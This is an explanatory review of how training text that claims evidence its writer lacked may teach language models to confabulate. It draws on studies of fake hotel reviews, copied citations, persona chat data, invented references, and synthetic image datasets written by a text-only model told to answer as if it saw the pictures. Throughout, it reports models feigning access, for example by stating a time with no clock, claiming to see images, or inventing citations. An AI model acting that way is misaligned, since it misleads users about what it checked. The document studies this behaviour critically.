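# Training on text that claims evidence its author never had, and how models learn to confabulate

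## Claims of evidence in text, and what confabulation means

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text, and the text it learns from is full of sentences like "I checked the log and the job finished at 14:02". (A log is a computer's record of what it did and when.) The writer of such a sentence reports both the time and how they learned it. Language models also produce sentences like this, sometimes when they had no log to open. Researchers usually call such output hallucination or confabulation, terms taken from psychiatry.

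Suppose three engineers each post the log sentence on a company forum. Asha read the time in the log and pasted the log lines above her message. Ben never opened the log, but his manager wanted an answer and 14:02 seemed about right. Carla read the log but posted only the sentence. If a model later trains on the forum, its training data includes Asha's log lines, but Ben's and Carla's posts are identical.

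All three engineers made an evidence claim, which is a statement, explicit or implied, that the writer saw, did, checked, remembers or knows something. They differ in access, meaning what a writer or model has to go on, such as an image, a file, a tool result, a memory or a stored fact. Ben claims to have looked at the log but never did, so his evidence is invented evidence. Carla had the evidence she claims, but it is unshared evidence because a model that learns to imitate her does not get it. Carla did nothing wrong, but no model could tell her message from Ben's by reading them.

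Suppose a developer writes a practice question for a model, "When did Tuesday's job finish?", and supplies the true answer, "14:02", with no words about checking. If the model did not learn that fact in earlier training, the answer is an unknown fact. This is easy to confuse with Carla's case, and one sentence can be both, but the remedies differ. Carla's sentence needs the log beside it so that the model can learn to read the time from a log. With an unknown fact, the model must learn the fact before it is trained to give the answer.

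### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a model of how language is distributed in the training text.

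A model learns many facts in training because they help it predict text. But the training penalty depends only on the text, not on whether anyone opened a log, so a model can learn when people write "I checked" without learning when they actually checked. The model writes by repeatedly drawing a likely next token and adding it to the text. After "the job finished at", the likely tokens are times of day, so the model will produce a time whether or not there is a log to take it from.

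Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People, or other models, write example prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers, usually under the same penalty. It now imitates a helpful assistant instead of the whole range of writers on the internet. If the person who wrote an answer looked something up and left it out of the prompt, the example has the same form as Carla's message.

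In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a human rater, a second model that predicts what raters would like, or an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs. Training at this stage mostly strengthens whatever scored well instead of imitating text, so the result depends on what the scorer can see. A rater who cannot tell whether the model opened the log cannot mark it down for pretending that it did. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that human raters prefer complete, polished answers and penalise admissions of ignorance, so training on their preferences favours confident assertion. DeVilling bases this argument on earlier studies, not new measurements. Kalai and colleagues cite contrary evidence that training on human preferences reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

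### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is model output that is stated as fact but is false or unsupported by the information the model had. Researchers have long disagreed about which of these two faults the word should describe. Šekrst (2026) recounts in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that the word entered AI through work on images, where programs generated objects that corresponded to nothing real. Language researchers then used it for text that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary that added information. With chatbots, which often answer without a source, the word spread to factual error in general.

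In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to undo that spread by judging hallucination against what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the prompt, and factuality against the world. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but still a hallucination, because the document doesn't support it. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Games, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination.

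In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count an answer as a hallucination only if it is wrong and expresses no doubt, so "I don't know" never qualifies. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Hallucination rates from different papers therefore often measure different things. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

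### Confabulation in patients

To confabulate is to fill a gap in memory or evidence with an invented account, without marking it as invented. The idea comes from clinical medicine. According to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, a history of memory research, Sergei Korsakoff described a disorder related to alcoholism between 1887 and 1891, in which patients quickly forgot recent events and produced "pseudo-reminiscences". *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of false-memory research, credits Bonhoeffer with distinguishing dream-like confabulations in 1901 from a "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory.

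*Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on everyday confabulation, gives the example of Henry, who has memory impairments after frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he has four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how both can be true, he explains that the children are adopted. They are not, but he believes what he is saying.

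Another case comes from epilepsy patients whose surgeons cut the nerve bundle joining the two halves of the brain as a treatment. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) retells the best-known experiment. The experimenters showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right. His left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, picked out a card with a shovel. When the experimenter asked why, the patient answered at once that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". The half of the brain that produced this explanation had no information about the snow, so the accurate reply would have been "I don't know".

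### Which word suits a model

The main objection to "hallucination" is that the word describes perception. People who hallucinate see or hear something that is not there, whereas a language model that invents a citation is not perceiving anything. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) proposed "confabulation" for this reason, while conceding that fewer people know the word. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton added that using "hallucination" loosely stigmatises people who have hallucinations. He made the point in a letter replying to the internist Teva Brender, and *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports the exchange. Brender agreed to give up "hallucination" but did not much like "confabulation", because defining it as lacking an intention to deceive already suggests that whatever confabulates has intentions.

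The argument continued in 2026, when *Borrowing Carefully* (Vannacci, 2026) again made the case that "hallucination" locates the error in the wrong faculty. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs, which turn sound into text and sometimes insert words that nobody spoke. They use "confabulation" for the facts that chatbots invent. They exclude models that repeat errors from their training data, and regard those models as simply misinformed. In their view, chatbots resemble patients in behaviour but not in mechanism.

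Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both words. They point out that specialists cannot agree on what confabulation is even in people, and that if it means only false memories of one's own past, it cannot apply to a chatbot, which has no personal past. This is a good objection to calling every wrong date a confabulation, but it is much weaker for a false claim like "I checked the log", which has the form of a personal memory and is wrong because the event never happened.

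A third candidate is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that chatbots aim only to produce humanlike text, and so are bullshitting even when the output is true. The word is attractive because it describes how the text came about, not just whether it is correct. But the piece also doubts that the output connects to any internal representation, which looks too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite findings that activity inside a model carries signals about whether its answer is right. Gunkel and Coghlan, whose position is summarised in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), object that "bullshit" also treats programs as people, and find "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt metaphors.

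Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, tried to test the choice empirically. If models confabulate, their unsupported output should read more like storytelling. They ran a classifier that scores how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, on three sets of dialogue. Unsupported replies averaged 0.620 against 0.518 for truthful ones in the first set, and 0.658 against 0.561 in the second. In the third, where ChatGPT had written the unsupported replies, the averages were closer, at 0.655 and 0.638. People had written the replies in the first set, so the result is at least as much about human writers as about models.

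Technical papers give "confabulation" conflicting meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, it means a wrong answer that is also arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one, depending only on the random draw. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists however the question is rephrased and whatever the sampling settings. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model can produce the right answer. They also report an earlier survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred a different word, "fabrication".

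"Hallucination" remains the most useful general term, if only because everyone uses it. It also covers cases where a model misreads a document it has. "Confabulation" is better kept for cases where invented content fills a gap, as in Ben's sentence.

### When the time is right and nobody checked

Ben's message contains two claims, one about when the job finished and one about how he knows. Suppose the job did finish at 14:02, and Ben had reasonable grounds for guessing that time because he knew the job starts at 14:00 every day and takes about two minutes. The time is correct, but "I checked the log" is still false. Someone else might check the log, misread it and report 14:20, in which case the time is wrong but the claim to have checked is true.

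Most clinical definitions of confabulation require the claim to be false. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) argues that they should not. He considers a patient who has lost access to his own biography and, when asked his age, gives the right number by chance. Bernecker counts this as confabulation because the answer does not depend on any record of the past in the way that a memory does. The same test works on the forum. If the log had shown 15:30, Asha and Carla would have written 15:30, but Ben would still have written 14:02.

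Feigned access is a model's claim to have seen, run, read or checked something that it did not. The term implies no intent to deceive. DeVilling reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model with no clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m., then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no way of knowing. Such a guess will occasionally be right, but it is still feigned access because the model has no clock to check.

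Accuracy tests cannot detect this, because a grader who checks only the time will mark Ben correct. The labelling scheme of Kim and colleagues also misses it, since a correct first answer counts as no hallucination. Under the definition that Šekrst adopts from earlier work on dialogue, a reply that cannot be verified from its source is a hallucination even if it happens to be true. To catch feigned access, an examiner needs a record of what the model opened.

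Overconfidence is a separate fault, usually measured by calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model can still mislead through its wording. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of 50 questions and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer as plain fact and readers can't tell which ones to doubt. The alternative is abstention, saying "I don't know" or "I cannot see that", as Ben could have done by writing that he had not looked.

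Imitation of training text is a plausible cause of models' feigned access and overconfidence, because a model learns the same words from Ben as from Carla and has no log in either case. But Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors follow even from training text that contains none, and they argue that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. A model might therefore write Ben's sentence without having read anyone like Ben. To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers need experiments in which they control what the writer saw, what the model sees and what it already knew.

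## Human writing that claims what the writer did not see or know

Ben guessed because his manager wanted an answer. Other people claim evidence they lack because someone pays them to, or because they trust a colleague's footnote. Many believe what they say. Researchers have studied such claims for decades, mostly without considering language models.

### Reviews of hotels the writer never stayed in

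For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues commissioned 400 fake hotel reviews through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker received the name and website of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels, and a dollar for an acceptable review. The researchers asked workers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review written as if by a customer. One fake begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary." For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor, with a similar spread of lengths.

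Three students then read 160 of the reviews, half of them fake, and tried to identify the fakes. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the first student clearly beat chance. They were mostly too trusting, and one of them called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. A classifier that used single words, word pairs and counts of psychological word categories was right 89.8% of the time on hotels that were not in its training data.

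The genuine hotel reviews had more physical detail, with words such as "floor", "bathroom", "small" and "location". The fake ones had more superlatives and more about the writer's life, such as a husband, a business trip or a vacation. They also used "I" and "my" more often, whereas liars in earlier research tended to avoid the first person. Ott and colleagues suggest that the fake reviewers, who had no experience of the hotel, were stressing their own presence to seem credible.

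On the forum, Ben's and Carla's posts were identical, so no reader could tell them apart. A review of a hundred words contains more clues, and a good text predictor could in principle learn to distinguish a remembered hotel from an imagined one. But the 89.8% figure probably overstates how well the classifier did this. Crowdworkers wrote the fakes and TripAdvisor members wrote the genuine reviews, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish those two groups. No one confirmed that the TripAdvisor reviewers had stayed at the hotels, and *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) notes that their reviews are only presumed truthful. The researchers later added 400 negative fakes, and according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), people did slightly better on those, at 61% compared with 57% for positive ones.

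### References that the author did not read

A scientific reference is also a claim to have evidence. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) write in *Fabricated citations* that each reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists" and supports the point being made. Most readers would also assume that the author had looked at the source.

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often writers cite papers they haven't read. They looked at a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to mistype a four-digit page number in the same way by accident, so nearly everyone who repeated a misprint must have copied the reference from someone else's list.

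As a first estimate, suppose that the people who introduced the 45 misprints had all consulted the original and that the other 151 had not. Then 45/196, or 23%, of these citers were readers. But some of the 45 could have made their error while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model of the process. Each new citer finds the reference in a paper that already cites the original. With probability *R* the citer consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations the expected number of distinct misprints is *D* = *NM*. The total number of misprints, *T*, grows faster, because copiers also pass on old ones:

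d*T*/d*N* = *M* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*) × *T*/*N*

Once the proportion of misprinted citations has settled down, this gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*)

which is 0.22 for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper. If the first citation was correct and the proportion is still rising, the answer drops to 0.17. Hence their headline figure, that only about 20% of citers read the original, where "reading" includes merely checking the reference in a reliable database.

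Copying a reference doesn't prove that the writer never read the paper. A physicist who read it years ago and then copied the reference from a colleague's bibliography would repeat the same misprint as one who never opened it. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that anyone with the original to hand had little reason to copy from elsewhere, which is fair, but it doesn't cover people who had read the paper and no longer had it. *An introduction to the theory of citing* also concedes that misprinted citations are an unrepresentative sample, since the people who made them were less likely to have read the paper than citers in general. Other estimates vary widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* mentions one study in which 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book, and another in which six out of seven citations were copies. The 20% figure suggests that copying is common,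 but it doesn't measure how many scientists read what they cite.

Most copied references are correct, so anyone who looks up the source will usually find it. The only false part is the implication that the author read it, as when Ben gets the time right without opening the log.

Other researchers have checked whether cited works support the claims attached to them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 such claims and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%). Around 8% were seriously wrong, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one early example, authors stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients"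 where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, put the error rate at 25.4%. The newer rate is lower because the analysis corrects for studies that inflate the rate by counting references instead of individual claims, not because scholarship improved. With the same correction, the older set of studies gives a rate of 17.0%, and the rate stays flat over time. Individual studies vary so much that the next one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

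An author who misreports a source may never have read it, or may have read it carelessly. The 16.9% therefore includes both Ben's fault and that of the engineer who opened the log and misread it, and nobody can separate the two using the published text alone.

### Sincere mistakes about one's own mind

People also claim to know why they did something, and they can be wrong even when they are careful. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that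 Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, rather than observing them. They cited cases in which outsiders, asked to guess, gave much the same reasons as the participants. The split-brain patient who explained the shovel by the chicken shed was doing something similar, but the hemisphere that gave the explanation had not seen the picture that prompted his choice.

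Critics have objected to the conclusion more than to the results. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that the experimenters could see the effect of a word pair by comparing groups, but each student had been in only one group and had nothing to compare. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people report accurately on what they are attending to during a task, and go wrong mainly when asked afterwards for reasons. Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings study, suggesting that shoppers who examined the pairs from left to right may have preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. "It looked better quality" could then be a true report of how they decided, with position only an indirect cause.

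Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some justified their choice by a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Explanations given after a swap were rated much like explanations of real choices for emotion, detail and certainty.

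In a later replication, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had a trained interviewer help people recall how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, people noticed 80% of the swaps. So people often had the evidence available but answered without consulting it.

In overclaiming studies, people say how familiar they are with names and terms, some of which the researchers made up. The standard questionnaire, by Paulhus and colleagues (2003), has 150 items, a fifth of them invented, and people commonly claim to know some of the invented ones. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of non-existent terms such as "annualized credit". Warning people that some terms were fake did not remove the pattern. Taking an easy geography quiz made people feel well informed, and they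 then claimed to know more places that do not exist.

Not all of this is boasting. "Annualized credit" is made up of real financial words and sounds familiar, so a person may honestly misremember having seen it. Ludeke and Makransky (2016) found that scores on the questionnaire did not agree with other measures of exaggeration, which casts doubt on whether it measures exaggeration.

Answers given in laboratory experiments make up very little of what models train on. But the people who give them also write product reviews, memoirs and forum posts, where they explain their decisions and claim to know things just as confidently, without an experimenter who can tell when they are wrong.

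### Conversations in character

Some chatbot training data contains invented experience by design. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) complained that existing chatbots had no consistent personality and too often gave non-specific answers like "I don't know". To make chatbots more engaging, they created Persona-Chat, a dataset in which people talk about lives that are not their own.

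Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" or "My father used to work for Ford". The researchers told them not to use real personal information. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a persona picked at random, with instructions to get to know each other. They produced 10,907 conversations containing 162,064 messages.

In a sample conversation, one worker's persona has four children and loves the television series *Game of Thrones*. The worker says that she and her children were about to watch it. When her partner asks how old the children are, she replies that they range from 10 to 21. The persona gives no ages, so she had to make them up.

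Nobody was deceived here, since both workers knew they were acting, and inventing the ages made for good role-play. But a model trained to predict the next message learns to answer when asked about its children. Zhang and colleagues trained models both with and without the personas. A model that sees the persona has a basis for claiming four children but not for giving their ages. Without the persona, it has no basis for either claim and learns to invent a family. A persona hidden from the model is like Carla's log in this respect, except that the persona is fictional.

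Later projects hired people to act. *When Crowd Meets Persona* (2023) describes a Korean dataset whose makers paid "persona actors" to chat with users. In a pilot, users found a persona more likeable when it showed a lot of empathy, for instance by sharing experiences. A developer who wants a likeable chatbot therefore has a reason to train it on accounts of experiences it has not had.

### Invented references in recent papers

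Since 2023, researchers have been publishing scientific papers that contain evidence invented by language models. A researcher asks a model for references, some of them do not exist, and the fake ones are published because nobody looked them up. The fake references are plausible. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, reproduce one that lists as authors three real psychologists who have published together, with a title made of words from their real papers and a page range that would fit the journal.

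The audits' figures need to be read in light of their different methods. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in open-access biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. According to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Practical Neurology notes two limits. The audit could not determine who or what had invented a reference, since paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate fraud are also possible sources. And Topaz and colleagues checked how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes they had missed.

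Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of invented references instead of judging each reference individually. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from four archives and measured how far the proportion without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Projecting to the end of the year gives 146,932 invented references for 2025. Most affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real ones. Zhao and colleagues also compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

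Naddaf and Quill report a higher rate. A company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists at *Nature* checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 of these, they could not find the source for at least one reference, which would imply more than 110,000 such publications in the whole year. The two results do not conflict, because Naddaf and Quill counted affected publications in all fields, whereas Topaz and colleagues looked only at biomedical papers and included only references with an identifier.

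Computer science papers also contain invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with an invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references in the 2025 SIGCSE conference proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

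Wholly invented references are the easiest faulty references to catch. The research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini, in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), calls them the "tip of the iceberg" and worries more about inaccurate or biased AI-generated references to real works.

New models may be ending the supply of invented references. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague. They took 50 well-known quirks of language models from earlier papers and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever invented a reference.

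The published papers remain, however, and Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often train models on these same archives. Cleaning up the archives is difficult. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works. Automatic filters make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The tool that caught the most faulty references (32) also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, so a developer who relied on it would discard about half of the good references.

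None of these figures measures how much of a pretraining corpus consists of claims whose writers lacked the evidence for them. The rates for references are proportions of references, not of all text, and the studies of reviews, self-knowledge and personas did not sample training data. This evidence shows that such text exists, but it does not show that the text causes models to behave the same way.

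The timing suggests that models did not learn to invent references mainly by imitating earlier fakes. Before chatbots were common, people occasionally cited works that do not exist. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* traces one such reference to papers dated 2019 and 2021. But ChatGPT was already inventing references freely in 2023, when only one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated one. Its training text was older still and contained many real references and very few fake ones, so it learned what a reference looks like without learning which ones exist.

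## Synthetic writing produced as if the author could see

Developers also produce text of this kind on purpose. They need more example conversations than they can pay people to write, so they have a language model write them. This synthetic data often implies that the model had evidence it lacked. The best-documented case is a large set of conversations about photographs, written by a model that could read only text.

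### LLaVA's training data

LLaVA is a vision model, meaning here a language model that also takes pictures as input. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues explain how they built it. They started from COCO, a public collection of photographs that people had already captioned and marked with boxes around objects. The version of GPT-4 they used accepted only text, so they gave it the captions and each box's label and four coordinates, such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]".

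In their prompt for conversations, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a visual assistant "seeing a single image", and that what it saw would be given as five sentences. The prompt continued, "Answer all questions as you are seeing the image." They also allowed only questions with definite answers, which gave GPT-4 little reason to write "I can't tell".

The prompt included worked examples. In one, a person asks whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill, which none of the captions states. The sample answer begins "Based on what I can see in the photo" and says that it is impossible to be sure. That doubt is reasonable for a writer who had only five captions, but the answer falsely attributes it to the photo, where the skis might have shown which kind of skiing it was.

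GPT-4 produced about 158,000 samples: 58,000 in conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required some reasoning. One sample in the paper describes people loading a car in an underground garage. It includes two backpacks and two suitcases, and places one backpack near the car's left rear wheel, although no wheel appears in the captions or boxes. One backpack and one suitcase also have almost identical coordinates, so they are probably a single bag that the annotators labelled twice, which anyone looking at the photograph would probably have noticed.

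Liu and colleagues then trained LLaVA on these samples together with the photographs. An existing vision program, CLIP, turns a picture into numerical features *Z*. A trainable matrix *W* converts these into vectors *H* = *WZ*, which are the same size as word vectors. Vicuna, an open language model, takes these vectors as input along with the question. The first stage of training adjusted only *W*, using 595,000 captioned pictures. The second adjusted *W* and Vicuna together on GPT-4's samples, with the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token applied only to the answers.

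LLaVA has the picture that GPT-4 lacked. This is the reverse of Carla's case, in which the writer had the log and the model did not. When GPT-4 wrote "The image features a black SUV," it falsely implied that it had looked at the image, but LLaVA can write the same sentence honestly because the photograph is in its input. If GPT-4 invented a detail, however, the photograph doesn't contain it, and the training still pushes LLaVA to report it.

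By default, GPT-4 did not claim to see pictures. Liu and colleagues also tried it on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, some with pictures. GPT-4 failed many of them because it reported that it lacked an image or a plot. One question asked whether a rocking chair was made of wood or silk. A version of LLaVA trained on ScienceQA told the reader to look at the picture, then said that the back and seat were silk. Without the picture, GPT-4 correctly answered wood, from general knowledge about chairs. Asked to judge between the two answers, it noted that it had no image and described LLaVA as an assistant "who claims to have seen the image".

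Text-only GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers for LLaVA's main benchmark, using captions and bounding boxes to answer 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs. It then rated its own answers and LLaVA's from 1 to 10. LLaVA's total score was 85.1% of the reference answers' total, compared with 21.5% before it was trained on GPT-4's samples. But a judge without the photographs cannot confirm a true detail that the captions omit, and may accept a false one that fits them. The 85.1% therefore measures how well LLaVA imitates caption-based answers at least as much as how well it interprets photographs.

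A second benchmark used 24 varied pictures with detailed descriptions written by people, and LLaVA scored 67.3% on it. When asked whether a fridge contained strawberry yogurt, LLaVA said yes, though the strawberries and the yogurt were separate items.

### Larger datasets with the same instruction

Other groups soon scaled the method up. In *SVIT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) had text-only GPT-4 write 4.2 million samples about 108,000 pictures. They gave it much more information about each picture, including an average of 42 short descriptions of particular regions. Their prompt was also more explicit that GPT-4 could not see the pictures. One instruction began "Though you do not receive the pixel data of the image", then asked for a description "as if you are directly looking at the image".

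The SVIT team also told GPT-4 to "not mention that the information source is the description". GPT-4 sometimes mentioned it anyway, so the team searched for answers that cited captions or descriptions and had GPT-4 rewrite them. In effect, they removed the sentences in which GPT-4 accurately disclosed its source. Their reason was practical, since a user who uploads a photo doesn't want to hear about captions, and the finished model won't have any.

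*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method to build LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 samples meant to reduce hallucination. The researchers gave GPT-4 bounding boxes and captions "as if it can 'see' the image", and deleted answers that mentioned the boxes or captions. But they also capped answers at 30 words, dropped questions about facial expressions because the annotations did not cover them, and added questions about objects that were not in the picture, which a model should answer by correcting the mistake. Training on this data raised the accuracy of the vision model mPLUG-Owl on such negative questions from 55% to 78%. Data written as if the author could see the image can therefore still teach a model to say that something is not there.

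The two teams' own quality checks were small. For SVIT, a manual check of 20 pictures and their data found that about 5% of the questions could have had a better answer. For LRV-Instruction, ten experts reviewed 500 samples and judged 85% of the answers acceptable.

### How much of the data was wrong

In a larger audit, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023, *HalluciDoctor*) found many more errors in LLaVA's data. They counted the sentences that mentioned an object not in the picture, a false relation between real objects (people flying kites when they were sitting and watching) or a false attribute, such as the wrong colour. To clean the data, they used software that split each answer into claims, turned each claim into a question and put it to several vision models that had the picture. If the models' answers did not agree well enough with the claim, ChatGPT removed it.

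To test whether the errors mattered, they trained the vision model MiniGPT-4 on the original and cleaned versions and had it describe 500 new pictures. The figures are percentages of sentences.

| Type of error | LLaVA data, original | LLaVA data, cleaned | MiniGPT-4 after original data | MiniGPT-4 after cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not in the picture | 28.1 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 19.6 |
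| False relation | 36.0 | 20.7 | 34.8 | 20.5 |
| False attribute | 33.7 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 21.9 |

A second model, mPLUG-Owl, also improved, with false objects falling from 32.6% to 22.2%. Cleaning did not make the models less capable, and MiniGPT-4's combined score on MME, a general test of vision models, rose from 1,149 to 1,207. Yu and colleagues then added edited pictures with familiar objects in unusual places, because a model that has mostly seen cars on roads tends to report a car whenever there is a road. This lowered MiniGPT-4's false objects further, to 16.6%.

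The figures for the data are rough because automatic tools, which also make mistakes, identified what was in each picture. The improvement after retraining is stronger evidence because people annotated the 500 test pictures.

Yu and colleagues blame the errors on the text-only author, but they found that a 2023 vision model with access to the pictures also made things up. It had drafted the roughly 3,500 descriptions used to train the original MiniGPT-4, which ChatGPT then tidied up. These descriptions contained false objects in 22.6% of sentences, false relations in 35.6% and false attributes in 31.6%, which is not much better than LLaVA's data.

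### An author that had the pictures

Later in 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) used it to write LVIS-Instruct4V, a dataset of 220,000 samples about 110,000 pictures. They mostly followed the same method and kept LLaVA's line about answering "as you are seeing the image", which was now true because GPT-4V was given the pictures.

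They then took LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA, and replaced the GPT-4 conversations in its training data with GPT-4V's. The comparison covers models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Test | 7B, GPT-4 data | 7B, GPT-4V data | 13B, GPT-4 data | 13B, GPT-4V data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, varied pictures | 63.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
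| MME | 1,510.7 | 1,472.9 | 1,531.3 | 1,572.0 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 85.3 |

The first three are general tests of how well a model answers questions about pictures. Only POPE targets hallucination, using questions about whether a named object is in the picture. With the GPT-4V data, scores improved clearly on the first two tests, were mixed on MME, and fell slightly on POPE. When Wang and colleagues combined both datasets, the POPE score was 86.0 for both sizes, essentially unchanged.

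It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from access to the pictures, because GPT-4V was also a stronger model than the text-only GPT-4 and received finer annotations and a longer prompt. A fair test would have GPT-4V write one dataset with the pictures and another from the captions alone, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

### Unsupported details and the claim to see

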